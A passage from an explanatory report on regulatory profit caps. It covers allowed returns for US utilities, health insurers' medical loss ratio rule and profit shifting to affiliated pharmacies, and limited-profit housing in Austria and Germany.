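| CAPM, central estimate | −0.2 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| CAPM, high estimate | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CAPM, low estimate | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 1995 return, adjusted for corporate bond yields | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1995 return, adjusted for half the change in Treasury yields | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| British allowed return | 1.5 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

Overall, the estimated premium of allowed returns over the cost of equity is one to five points over the past three decades. Its size is much less certain than its direction. The half-adjustment rule, which Vermont's commission uses, leaves almost no gap in recent years. But that rule assumes that the 1995 return was right and that the cost of equity moves only half as much as bond yields, which is close to how commissions have adjusted allowed returns anyway. The high CAPM estimate is doubtful because it implies that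 utilities earned far less than their cost of equity in the 1980s, when they kept investing heavily.

Rode and Fischbeck had already found, in 1,596 electricity cases, that the average allowed return rose from 2.77 percentage points above the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds in 1980 to 6.68 points above it in 2018. Greater risk does not explain the increase, at least by the usual measures. Utilities had less debt relative to equity than in the early 1980s, their underlying businesses had become less sensitive to the stock market, and the market risk premium had fallen. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis add that the median credit rating of electricity utilities is A−, the same as throughout the 1990s.

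### Why the gap has lasted

Allowed returns rise faster than they fall when Treasury yields change. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated the long-run relationship between the two, then how quickly returns moved back towards it, with separate speeds for increases and decreases. A one-point change in yields eventually changes the allowed return by about half a point in either direction, but the adjustment is faster when yields rise. Because the model assumes the same long-run relationship in both cases, this asymmetry can't by itself explain a permanent gap. Repeated delays in lowering returns can still keep them high for years.

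Utilities often decide when to file a rate case, which probably causes part of the delay. A company will want a new case quickly if its cost of equity has risen, but can wait if it has fallen. Comparing cases within the same company and state, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the gap was about 0.14 points wider for each extra year between cases.

Commissions' own habits also affect allowed returns. Rode and Fischbeck noticed that as average returns approached 10% between 2010 and 2015, decisions bunched around that figure, with few below it. This resembles the bunching described earlier, except that regulators produced it rather than companies. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that commissions often round to whole numbers. On the rate base in the example, rounding by half a percentage point is worth $25 million a year.

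Settled cases end in higher returns than cases argued to a decision. The raw difference in Rode and Fischbeck's data is 1.65 points, but it compares cases from different years. Among cases from the same month, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found a difference of about 0.3 points. They also found weak evidence that commissions are more generous when wholesale energy is cheap and customers' bills are low. They write that a 1% rise in wholesale prices goes with a gap 0.3 points narrower, but their regression uses the logarithm of the price, so a doubling of prices goes with a gap about 0.2 points narrower.

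One recommendation is that commissions review returns on a fixed schedule and publish their own estimate before the utility presents one. A schedule alone may not be enough to lower returns. California already requires its large utilities to apply for a review of their returns every three years, and its allowed returns are still above the national average.

### More capital and higher bills

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis measured the effect on investment by comparing each company's successive rate cases in the same state. They tested whether a company's capital grew more when the gap between its allowed return and Treasury yields widened, after removing changes common to all utilities. An extra percentage point in that gap was associated with 3–4% more capital in the 2025 working paper and 2–4% more in the final version (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026), published in the *Journal of Public Economics*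 in July.

Operating costs did not clearly rise, which suggests that companies responded to the reward for owning capital rather than spending more on everything. Capital increased most clearly in local distribution networks. Earlier evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect was weak, partly because researchers had small samples or compared different companies. This study avoids both problems. It cannot rule out reverse causation, since a commission that wants more investment may allow a higher return to get it. It also cannot separate new construction from assets that a utility bought from another company.

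The result also differs from the model, in which a higher allowed return leads to less capital rather than more, as the earlier table shows. The most likely reason is that a real utility can't keep adding capital until its return falls to the limit. It has to persuade a commission to approve each plan, and it will try harder when each approved dollar earns more.

Over three decades, excess returns cost customers an average of $7.2 billion a year in 2019 dollars, with a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion depending on the CAPM estimate. Of the average, $6.2 billion came from the high return on capital that utilities would have owned anyway, which is a transfer of money to shareholders. The other $1 billion came from additional capital, although economists have studied that problem most since 1962. More than four fifths of the total came from electricity, where the excess was roughly 3%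 of the investor-owned companies' 2019 sales.

Campaigners give much higher figures. John Farrell of ILSR, which advocates local control of energy, cites overpayments of up to $50 billion a year. A thirty-year average probably understates the current cost, because utilities own far more capital than they did in the 1990s, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

### Recent cuts

Commissions have come under pressure to lower returns as electricity bills have risen, but the averages have hardly changed. S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026) puts the average allowed return for electricity at 9.84% in both 2025 and the first half of 2026. The average for gas fell from 9.87% to 9.83%.

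In December 2025, California's utility commission cut the allowed returns of four large utilities by 0.3 percentage points each. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, said this took them to their lowest level since 2006.

| Company | Allowed in 2025 | Company's request | Sierra Club's proposal | Allowed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric | 10.28% | 11.3% | 6.22% | 9.98% |
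| Southern California Edison | 10.33% | 11.75% | 6.11% | 10.03% |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 10.23% | 11.25% | 6.15% | 9.93% |
| Southern California Gas | 10.08% | 11% | 6.21% | 9.78% |

The requests and proposals were up to 5.6 percentage points apart, and the commission ended close to where it had started. It first proposed a cut of 0.35 points, then made the cut smaller after the companies objected, according to E&E News' *California regulators propose softening cuts to utilities' return on equity*.

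Growth in the rate base far outweighed the cut. Commissioner Houck, quoted in the trade publication Utility Dive, said the lower rates of return would reduce the four companies' total return by almost $100 million in 2026. Recent increases in the rate base had raised that return by $840 million. Because the cap was a percentage, the companies could earn more by enlarging the amount it applied to, as the Victorian gas companies did by issuing new shares.

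Other commissions have made or considered similar cuts. In March 2026 California reduced the allowed return of a smaller company, Liberty Utilities, from 10% to 9.75% (S&P Global, 2026). In August, staff of Wisconsin's commission recommended 9.5% for Wisconsin Public Service Corporation, which had 9.8% and wanted 9.9%, according to another S&P Global (2026) note. In November the same commission gave We Energies a smaller price increase than it had requested and limited its profits on cost overruns, according to *We Energies customers face another rate hike* (Kiefer, 2026). The limit on overruns directly addresses the incentive that Averch and Johnson described, because without it a project that goes over budget adds to the capital on which the company earns a return.

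Companies can also challenge a commission's decisions in court. After gas companies appealed, Connecticut's regulator had to decide two gas cases again because of procedural errors by its former chair. In September 2026 it ordered price cuts for a second time (Moritz, 2026, *After gas companies' appeal, PURA again orders rate cuts*).

### Would lower returns deter investment?

Utilities reply that lower returns would make it harder to pay for the grid. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) said that California's proposed cut did not account for higher risks at a time when the state needed investment. Aii, an infrastructure think tank, warns that caps on returns can weaken utilities' credit, raise their financing costs and delay projects. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2025) accepts that setting returns too low could raise borrowing costs for years.

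The argument is correct if allowed returns are close to what investors require. If allowed returns are well above that level, a cut reduces what shareholders receive but leaves them willing to invest. Share prices can help show which is the case. When a utility earns exactly what investors require, its shares should sell for about the value of the capital behind them. If it earns twice as much, they should sell for about double, like the £100 gas shares that paid 10% and sold for £200. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025) argues that allowed returns exceed the market cost of capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that its author, Mark Ellis, used share prices and found a gap similar to the larger of their own estimates. The group campaigns against high utility profits, and expected growth or unregulated subsidiaries can also raise a share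 price. Still, share prices well above the value of the capital are hard to reconcile with a claim that investors are reluctant.

The borrowing argument is weaker for small cuts. At the example company, a cut of 0.3 points saves customers $15 million a year. Since the company has equal amounts of debt and equity, interest on the entire debt would have to rise by 0.3 points to cancel the saving, but bonds already issued keep their old rates.

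Utilities' investment responds somewhat to the allowed return. If Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's estimate also holds for cuts, reducing the allowed return by one percentage point would leave a utility with 2–4% less capital. The example company would have $200 million to $400 million less, while its customers would immediately save $50 million a year. Whether customers would be better off depends on which projects the company dropped. Some would be equipment that costs more than the repair crew it replaces, but others might be lines that a region needs, particularly where slow permitting already holds back construction.

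Britain has attracted investment in its networks with allowed returns that were usually lower than American ones, though its regulation and investors differ in many ways. *The Tale of Two Grids*, by the investment firm Gabelli, forecasts that American utilities will invest a record $240 billion in 2026 despite the recent cuts to allowed returns. Demand from data centres is driving much of the spending, and companies planned many of the projects before the cuts, so the forecast is only modest evidence that lower returns do no harm. The cuts have also been small, at 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points in California, so they are weak evidence of how investors would react to the 6% return that Sierra Club proposed.

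## The minimum share of premiums that American health insurers must spend on care

An American health insurer's permitted profit depends on how much it collects in premiums, whereas an electricity utility's depends on how much capital it owns. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 requires health insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical care and to refund customers if they spend less. Insurers call the share spent on care the medical loss ratio because they count claims as losses.

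### How the rule works

The U.S. Code's *Bringing down the cost of health care coverage* sets the minimum at 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers and 85% for those sold to large employers. Spending to improve the quality of care also counts towards the minimum, and insurers subtract taxes and regulatory fees from premiums before calculating the ratio. An insurer that falls short owes its customers a rebate equal to the shortfall multiplied by its premiums. An insurer with $100 million of premiums and a ratio of 77% would owe $3 million under the 80% minimum.

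The remaining 20% or 15% has to cover administration and marketing as well as profit. An insurer that spends 12% of its premiums on overheads can therefore make at most 8% under the 80% rule. The rule limits the profit margin but not the dollar amount, so an insurer that may keep $20 from a $100 premium may keep $30 from a $150 premium. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance programme for older Americans, has the stricter 85% minimum, but its insurers reported average profits of $1,730 per member in 2021, at least double those in the individual and employer markets, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9644, Medicare Advantage MLR Transparency Act* (2026). Older people need more care, so insurers receive more revenue for covering them, and 15% of that revenue is a large sum.

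The rule took effect in 2011, and since 2014 insurers have calculated the share of premiums spent on care over three years. Suppose an insurer that must spend at least 80% collects $100 a year in premiums and pays claims of $70, $80 and $90. A yearly test would make it rebate $10 for the first year, but under the three-year test it owes nothing because it spent 80% over the whole period.

Insurers can't change the minimum, but a state may raise it, and the federal health secretary may adjust it if the individual market is unstable. Insurers did lobby over which expenses counted as care, including nurses' telephone hotlines, according to the American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019).

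The rule does not apply to health plans in which the employer pays its employees' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process the claims. About two thirds of people with insurance through their work are in such plans, according to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, an analysis by McGough, Ortaliza and Cox (2026) for the health policy organisation KFF.

### Why an insurer may let claims rise

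An insurer that collects $100 in premiums under the 80% rule keeps the following amounts, from which it must also pay its overheads.

| Claims | Rebate | Left for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | $10 | $20 |
| $75 | $5 | $20 |
| $80 | $0 | $20 |
| $85 | $0 | $15 |

If claims rise from $70 to $80, the insurer loses nothing and may even gain, because negotiating with hospitals and checking bills cost money that comes out of its $20. If it has been spending $2 on this work to keep claims at $70, it can stop, let claims rise to $80 and make $2 more profit, while its customers lose a $10 rebate. Once claims exceed $80, the insurer again keeps every dollar it saves.

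Over a longer period, higher claims can also justify higher premiums. If c is the cost of claims and k is the minimum ratio, the highest premium the insurer can charge without owing a rebate is c ÷ k. Its margin is then

c ÷ k − c = c(1 − k) ÷ k.

With k at 0.8, the permitted margin is a quarter of claims. If claims rise from $80 to $88, the permitted premium rises from $100 to $110 and the margin from $20 to $22. This resembles the Averch–Johnson result for utilities, except that all medical spending raises the permitted margin, not just capital. A utility commission can also refuse to let a company recover imprudent spending, whereas no regulator decides whether an insurer's claims were necessary. The main restraint on insurers is that customers may leave if premiums rise.

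Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019) formalized and tested this argument in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*. In their model, a monopoly insurer chooses its price and how much to spend on holding down medical costs. A binding minimum makes it spend less on cost control, so total claims rise. Premiums could rise or fall, because the rule forces the insurer to charge less for any given level of medical costs but also leads it to let those costs increase.

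### What insurers did after 2011

Before the ACA, 29 states had minimum ratios, but the median was only 65% and states seldom enforced them based on insurers' actual results. In 2010, 52% of people in the individual market had an insurer with a ratio below 80%. The federal rule was therefore a large change for some insurers and almost none for others.

In the 2018 draft of their article, Cicala and colleagues used this difference to compare insurers likely to fall short of the new minimum with insurers that already met it. They grouped insurers by their average ratio from 2006 to 2010, which makes it less likely that one year of unusually low claims would put an insurer in the wrong group. For the individual market, they had data on 184 insurers, counting a company separately in each state. They stopped at 2013 because the ACA overhauled that market the following year.

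After 2011, the low-ratio insurers' medical loss ratios rose by 7.3 percentage points relative to the others. These insurers had averaged about 8 points below the minimum, so the increase nearly closed the gap. The increase in their claims per customer averaged about 7%, growing from just under 5% in the first year to more than 11% by 2013. In the group market, where employers buy the policies, claims rose by about 2%, but that estimate is imprecise. The data combined small and large employers, whose policies have different minimums, so it was hard to tell which insurers were below the minimum.

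The article concludes that premiums were unaffected. The central estimate is a fall of 2.5%, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 7% to a rise of 2%. A second version of the test, which accounts for how far below the minimum each insurer was, finds lower premiums, mostly in 2011. By 2013 the reduction was smaller and no longer statistically clear. Some insurers may have cut prices at first, when it was too soon to change what they spent on care. The main estimate also assumes that low-ratio insurers' premiums, which had been falling relative to other insurers' before the rule, would have continued to do so without it.

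By 2013, the share of people in the individual market whose insurer was below the 80% minimum had fallen to 30%, and many more people than before had an insurer very close to it. *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act* (Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, 2020) found that plans above the minimum also moved towards it. Some insurers may therefore have treated the minimum as a target and reduced the share of premiums they spent on care. But some of this movement would happen without any rule, because a year of unusually high claims tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

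It is less clear what the extra claims paid for. Sicker customers are an unlikely explanation. Even if the low-ratio insurers had gained 20% more customers, about the most consistent with the data, the newcomers would have had to cost 42% more than existing customers to produce the increase. Relabelling overheads as quality improvement can't explain much either, since that category was only about 1% of premiums. The remaining possibilities are that insurers paid doctors and hospitals more, which doesn't benefit customers, or offered more generous coverage, which reduces what customers pay when they are ill. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had very likely lowered customers' out-of-pocket costs.

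Some insurers appear to have avoided paying rebates by overstating their claims. Insurers have to estimate part of each year's claims because some bills arrive after the year ends. *Accounting-Based Regulation* (Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk, 2018) found that insurers consistently overstated these estimates when more accurate ones would have triggered a rebate. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the study, about 14% of insurers did this, depriving policyholders of hundreds of millions of dollars.

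### Paying the insurer's own pharmacy

An insurer that lets an independent hospital charge more avoids a rebate, but the hospital gets the money. If the insurer's parent company also owns the supplier, the parent can keep the money. For example, an insurer under an 85% rule that collects $100 in premiums and has $75 of claims owes a $10 rebate. If it pays its parent's pharmacy $10 more for the same drugs, its claims rise to $85, it owes no rebate, and the parent keeps the $10.

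| | Original price | $10 more to own pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $100 | $100 |
| Claims | $75 | $85 |
| Rebate | $10 | $0 |
| Left for the insurer | $15 | $15 |
| Extra profit at the pharmacy | $0 | $10 |
| Left for the whole group | $15 | $25 |

The group keeps $25, as it would have without a cap. The insurer's accounts show 85% of premiums spent on care, but patients received no more care. The owners of the New York nursing home described earlier took out profit in much the same way, through inflated rent.

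Kakani, Yde and colleagues (2026), in *Profit Regulation and Strategic Transfer Pricing by Vertically Integrated Firms*, looked for this in Medicare Part D, which offers older Americans drug coverage through private insurers. An 85% minimum has applied to these plans since 2014, and insurers that fall short must refund the difference to the government. Medicare also stops a plan from taking new members if it falls short for three years in a row, and expels it after five. The rule does not limit pharmacies' profits.

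The study used a 20% sample of Medicare members' drug claims from 2010 to 2016 and covered seven companies that owned both insurers and pharmacies. It compared the price an insurer paid its own pharmacies with the price it paid others for the same drug under the same plan. If a drug became more expensive everywhere, both prices would rise and the comparison would be unaffected. The main estimate leaves out 2013, when the government published the detailed rules and insurers had already begun to respond.

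Prices at the insurers' own pharmacies rose by 9.5% relative to prices elsewhere. The relative increase was 17.8% among plans with a ratio below 90% in 2014 and 2.9% among other plans. Prices at the two sets of pharmacies had followed similar trends before 2013, which makes it more likely that the rule caused the change.

Only about a quarter of plans spent less than 90% of premiums on care, so the cap did not constrain most of the market, but it still changed conduct near the limit. The true difference may be even larger than estimated, because the earliest available ratios are from 2014. Insurers had already raised prices by then, so some plans may have been above 90% because they had paid their own pharmacies more.

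The average increase makes the sums involved look larger than they were, because it gives every prescription equal weight and about 85% of prescriptions were for ordinary generic drugs. Generic prices rose by 11.2%, but from an average of 82 cents a day, so the increase was about 9 cents. Specialty drug prices rose by 0.7%, or about 33 cents on an average of $47 a day. The price increases added $1.2 billion to drug spending from 2014 to 2016, which was about 2% of what the insurers spent at their own pharmacies and equivalent to about 5% of their profits.

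| Who paid | $ million, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|
| The insurers themselves | 905 |
| Medicare | 259 |
| Patients | 22 |
| Drug manufacturers | 21 |
| Total | 1,207 |

The first $905 million only moved between companies with the same owner. Medicare paid a little over a fifth of the total because it covered 80% of drug spending for patients with very high costs and paid the deductibles of many poorer patients. Higher prices at an insurer's own pharmacy therefore brought new money into the group, which gives insurers a reason to raise them even without a cap. But this reason also existed before 2014, so it does not explain why prices rose when they did.

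Plan members may have recovered part of the money. Yde (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Regulated Profits in Pharmacy Benefits Markets*, estimated a model of the same market. In the model, insurers with their own pharmacies raise internal drug prices but reduce premiums. Moving profit to the pharmacy makes each new member more valuable to the group, so the group can afford to charge less for insurance.

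### Doctors and surgery centres

Pharmacy payments are a small part of most insurers' costs, so payments to doctors could move far more money. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health care company by revenue, owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare and a medical business called Optum, which has more than 90,000 affiliated doctors. *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) compares UnitedHealthcare's payments with those of rival insurers. UnitedHealthcare paid 62% more than its rivals to Optum practices and 38% more to other practices, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Relative to what rivals paid, its payments were therefore about 17% higher for Optum practices than for others (1.62 divided by 1.38).

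This evidence is weaker than the Part D study's because it compares prices in 2024 alone, rather than before and after a rule. Optum practices might be better or have more bargaining power, although what rival insurers pay them should reflect some of that. UnitedHealth said that it pays Optum in line with other providers and that the study "cherry-picks data" (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

A later study found the opposite pattern at outpatient surgery centres that UnitedHealthcare owned, where it paid lower fees than three rival insurers (Becker's ASC, *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures*). This counts against the idea that UnitedHealthcare overpays all its subsidiaries, but the gap could also mean that the centres charge rival insurers more.

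Kakani and colleagues suggest that the rule may have encouraged insurers to buy pharmacies and other suppliers, though they did not test this. Six companies that combine insurance with such businesses accounted for about 82% of Medicare Part D's $275.9 billion of spending in 2023, according to the health department inspector general's *Impacts of Vertical Integration in Medicare Part D on Sponsors' Drug Costs* (2026).

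### The case for the rule

The rule's defenders can point to large rebates to customers. Insurers had paid $14.4 billion by the end of 2025 and expect to pay another $759 million for 2026, according to McGough and colleagues. The yearly total peaked at $2.5 billion in 2020, largely because insurers had raised premiums steeply in 2018. It was still $2.1 billion in 2021, when the three-year average also included the first year of the pandemic, in which patients used less care than expected. Without the rule, insurers would presumably have kept most of that windfall.

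Insurers paid $1.64 billion in rebates in 2025, according to CMS, the federal agency that enforces the rule. The money went to 8.6 million people, who received an average of $192 each. State averages ranged from nothing in nine states to $2,254 in Hawaii, where fewer than 1,700 people benefited. The rebates equaled about 0.3% of the $509 billion in premiums that Mark Farrah Associates, a data company, reports for the three markets.

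The rule can have a large effect even when rebates are small, because insurers can avoid rebates by cutting premiums or letting claims rise. Insurers can also owe rebates when the average company spends well above the minimum. In the individual market, insurers spent 93% of premiums on claims in 2025, but some still owed rebates because their ratios in 2023 and 2024 had been low.

Officials have claimed savings beyond the rebates. An early government announcement, reposted by United Policyholders as *health care law saves consumers over 1 billion*, said the rule had led many plans to lower prices or improve coverage. CMS estimated the savings on premiums by applying insurers' old ratios to their current claims. If an insurer now charges $100 and pays $80 in claims, but its ratio used to be 70%, this method assumes that it would have charged $114 without the rule, an apparent saving of $14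 for customers. But if the insurer charged $100 all along and let claims rise from $70 to $80, customers saved nothing on their premiums.

The other argument is that the rule makes insurers cut their overheads. Massachusetts has its own version, and Mass Insider (2025) quotes the state's insurance commissioner as saying that enforcement encourages insurers to "reduce administrative overhead". The federal rule may have had the same effect. Cicala and colleagues estimate that administrative spending per customer fell by about 13% at low-ratio insurers, though they had only one year of data from before the rule and the estimate is only weakly significant. Overheads were between 10% and 13% of premiums, so the saving was worth less than 2% of premiums, compared with about 5% for the increase in claims. Some of the overhead that insurers cut may also have paid for negotiating prices and checking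 bills, in which case the cuts helped to cause the increase in claims.

### Proposed repairs

Several proposals would keep the minimum but make profit shifting harder. The House Ways and Means Committee says insurers are "gaming the system" by owning medical providers, and the bill it describes would make Medicare Advantage plans publish more about their revenue and spending. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also wants benchmarks for what insurers may pay their subsidiaries. A bill in the Florida Senate would apply this idea to Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. The state would no longer count payments to affiliates above market rates as an expense when it calculates how much profit a plan must share.

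A benchmark based on market prices would miss some of the profit shifting. In 2012, before the Part D rule, insurers paid their own pharmacies about 6% less than they paid others for the same drugs. An average increase of 9.5% from that level would leave them paying only about 3% more, so a ban on above-market prices would have allowed roughly the first two thirds of that increase. Kakani and colleagues also suggest applying the limit to a group's total health care profits, which would remove the gain from moving money between subsidiaries but require a regulator to examine the accounts of every pharmacy and medical practice in the group. A bipartisan bill in Congress would go further and ban companies from owning both insurers and medical providers (McNulty 2026, *Bipartisan Break Up Big Medicine Act Targets Vertical Integration in Health Care*). That would stop insurers from shifting profit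 to their own doctors, but they would still have no reason to save money when claims were below the minimum.

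## Limited-profit housing in Austria, Germany and New York

A rented building can earn money for many decades, so housing shows whether a low cap survives after the owner has paid off construction. Austria, Germany and New York limited landlords' returns to 6% a year or less and gave them public support in exchange. Austria's limit is still in force. Germany ended its limit in 1990, after a scandal at the largest company it covered, and New York let landlords opt out after 20 years.

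### How the Austrian limit works

Austria's limited-profit housing associations are private cooperatives or companies. *Gemeinnützige Bauvereinigungen in Österreich*, a brochure from their federation, GBV, reports 182 associations with about 700,000 rented homes. They housed 17.0% of Austrian households in 2025, while private landlords housed 19.5% (Statistics Austria, 2026). In 1971 their rented homes made up only 9% of the housing stock, according to *The Price-Dampening Effect of Non-profit Housing* (Klien, Huber and colleagues, 2023).

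Kössl, who works for the federation, explains in *The system of limited-profit housing in Austria* (2022) that the Limited-Profit Housing Act requires an association to charge neither more nor less than it spends on building, financing and managing a block. The permitted costs include a return of up to 3.5% on the association's own money in the building. Once the association has repaid the loans, usually after 30 to 40 years, it replaces the loan payments in the rent with a flat charge, which the Act set at €1.95 per square metre a month in 2022. Kössl gives the following rents for a typical building in Vienna.

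| € per square metre a month | While repaying loans | After repaying them |
|---|---|---|
| Loan payments | 4.29 | 0 |
| Return on the association's own money | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| Flat charge | 0 | 1.95 |
| Repair fund | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| Reserve for vacancies and other risks | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Administration and services | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| VAT | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Total rent | 8.78 | 7.76 |

Once the building is paid off, the association has to lower the rent by 12%, whereas a commercial landlord could keep charging whatever new tenants would pay. The flat charge and the return on the association's own money still produce a surplus, which it must spend on housing, so the surplus mainly benefits future tenants.

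Section 10 of the Act limits the total dividend to a percentage of the money shareholders paid in (*Art. 1 § 10 WGG Vermögensrechtliche Behandlung der Mitglieder*, in the legal database JUSLINE). This is the same percentage that applies to the association's own money in its buildings, so it was also at most 3.5% in 2022. Shareholders who leave get back what they paid in, plus their share of that year's distributable profit.

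If an Austrian limited-profit housing association is a company, its shares cannot be sold for more than the sum paid in. Under *Art. 1 § 10a WGG*, as published by JUSLINE, a sale needs the state government's consent, and the government must refuse if the price is higher. British community interest companies have a related restriction, the asset lock. Victorian gas shares, by contrast, could sell for double their face value.

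Since tenants pay whatever a building costs, an association has little financial reason to build cheaply. The Act relies on detailed limits and inspection instead. It restricts managers' salaries and what an association may charge for administration, which was up to €248.16 per flat per year in 2022. It also requires managers to be independent of the construction industry, so that they don't award overpriced contracts to their own firms. Every association must belong to an auditing association, whose auditors check each year whether its members have obeyed the Act and spent money efficiently. A state official attends the meeting where the auditors report their findings. The state can order further checks, reclaim subsidies or, very rarely, withdraw limited-profit status.

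### Attempts to get round it

The gas companies enlarged the capital on which they could pay dividends, and at least one Austrian association did something similar. *RS Vwgh 1994/11/29 94/05/0114* (1994), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, concerns an association that had calculated two years of dividends on capital of 524 million schillings instead of 75 million, making its ceiling about seven times what it should have been. The Act counts only money that shareholders paid in. The judges explained that an association must not be able to put profits into reserves, convert the reserves into share capital and then pay dividends on that capital.

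Enforcement can be slow. In December 2001 Vienna's government ordered another association to recover about 8 million schillings (€580,000) in dividends it considered unlawful, for the years 1969 to 1995. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) suspended the order while it considered an appeal.

Investors have also acquired an association by buying the company that owns it. A judgment on JUSLINE describes an association in Vienna with paid-in capital of €6.03 million, on which a 3.5% dividend would be about €211,000 a year. A parent company holds all but €100 of that capital. In 2018 the city's government refused to approve two 2017 transfers of shares in the parent company. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien, the city's administrative court, later refused consent to another sale. Parliament meanwhile clarified, retroactively, that buying a holding company that owns an association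 requires the same approval as buying the association directly. Disputes like this suggest that the cap binds, because few buyers would go to court over shares that could never yield more than a small fixed dividend.

Homes can legally leave the sector if tenants buy them. Many tenants in homes built since 1994 may buy after five years (previously ten), at very small discounts. By 2022, tenants had bought about 48,000 of the roughly 200,000 homes the rule covered.

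### Rents inside and outside the sector

In 2025 the average monthly rent, including running costs, was €8.8 per square metre in limited-profit homes and €12.1 in homes owned by neither a limited-profit association nor a municipality. These figures come from Land Steiermark's *Durchschnittliche Miete (inkl. Betriebskosten) nach Rechtsverhältnis* (2026), a table published by the state government of Styria. Limited-profit rents were 27% lower, but the two groups of homes differ in age, quality and location. Klien and Streicher, economists at the Austrian research institute WIFO, adjusted for such differences in 2021 and still found a gap of €2.3 per square metre, according to Kössl. A household in a 70-square-metre flat saves about €160 a month, and the associations' tenants together save about €1.2 billion a year.

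Associations may also reduce other landlords' rents by competing with them for tenants. Klien, Huber and colleagues compared districts where associations had different shares of the rental market, and tracked rents as those shares grew. When the share rose by 10% (apparently ten percentage points), the gap between limited-profit rents and unregulated private rents narrowed by 30 to 40 cents per square metre. They conclude that private rents were about 5% lower as a result. The effect was weak where associations owned few homes relative to private landlords.

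This is the best available estimate, but not a firm one. High rents may attract commercial builders to a district and so reduce the associations' share, which would produce the same pattern without any effect of competition. To address this, Klien and colleagues also used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in the share that have an outside cause. The results pointed the same way but were less precise. The gap could also narrow because limited-profit rents rose, for example where associations had added expensive new buildings. Two of the five authors worked for the associations' federation, and the city of Vienna commissioned the study.

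*Sozialer Wohnbau und Wohnkostenentwicklung* (Baumgartinger and Jäger, 2026) compares Vienna with other cities and also concludes that its large, permanent stock of social housing helps to stabilise rents. But the city owns nearly half of that stock, so the effect can't be attributed to the limited-profit associations alone.

### Neue Heimat and the end of the German limit

A similar law in Germany capped limited-profit housing companies' dividends at 4% of paid-in capital and exempted the companies from corporation tax. The largest, Neue Heimat ("New Home"), belonged to the trade unions and still had 270,000 homes in 1986. Kramper (2012), in *Das Ende der Gemeinwirtschaft*, describes it as the largest housing and urban development group in the Western world.

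In February 1982 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Neue Heimat's chairman, Albert Vietor, and several other executives held stakes in three firms that supplied the group's housing estates with district heating, heating oil and aerials. Part of what the estates spent on these services therefore ended up as private profit for the executives. Some weeks later the magazine reported that executives also had stakes in Terrafinanz, a land company. It had bought land on the edge of Munich twenty years earlier and resold it to Neue Heimat at a profit. Kramper considers the Terrafinanz deal the most damaging.

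The dividend limit applied to the unions as shareholders, but nothing limited what the executives' own firms could earn. This was profit shifting, as American insurers later practised with their pharmacies, but here the managers took the money rather than the owners. German law required regular audits, but it was journalists who exposed the deals. The supervisory board dismissed Vietor within a week. He sued and lost, because he had clearly breached his duties over Terrafinanz. According to Kramper, none of the others could be held liable, because their conduct had been dishonourable but not illegal.

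Austria now restricts such deals (JUSLINE, *Art. 1 § 9a WGG Unwirksame und genehmigungspflichtige Rechtsgeschäfte*). Some contracts between an association and its board members are void outright, and others are void unless the supervisory board approves them unanimously. The rule also covers board members' close relatives, and the association must list the approved contracts in a yearly report. The rule might not have stopped Vietor, who used front men to hide some of his interests.

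The executives' deals were too small compared with Neue Heimat's debts to have bankrupted it. Kramper blames its business policy. The company had grown quickly with very little equity, and when the housing shortage eased in the mid-1970s it expanded abroad instead of shrinking. It bought land in Latin America with dollar loans, then could not control the cost of repaying them when local currencies fell. By 1985 the group owed DM 17.1 billion. In September 1986 the unions' holding company sold it to a Berlin baker for one mark, and the creditor banks soon forced the holding company to buy it back.

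Neue Heimat closely fits Hansmann's prediction that managers who gain nothing from producing a surplus would pursue size and prestige, but the cap was probably not the main cause of its expansion. The unions wanted their companies to grow for political reasons and fully supported the strategy. Their bank and their supermarket chain also got into serious trouble in the 1980s, although the housing law did not apply to either. Neue Heimat had also founded a separate company in 1962 to build shopping centres, which let it work "beyond its non-profit obligations" (Architekturmuseum 2019). By the time the group was losing hundreds of millions of marks a year, the 4% limit had no effect because there was no profit to distribute.

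The German parliament abolished limited-profit status in 1990, which removed the dividend limit from well-run companies as well. The tax exemption returned on 1 January 2025, but for a much narrower group. According to Haus des Stiftens' *Wohngemeinnützigkeit wird wieder eingeführt*, letting homes at a discount to people below an income limit now counts as a charitable purpose. The limit is five times the standard rate of social assistance, or six times for single people and single parents, and tenants have to meet it only when they move in. The landlord is exempt from corporation tax and trade tax. German charities may not distribute profits to their members, so the dividend cap, formerly 4%, is now zero.

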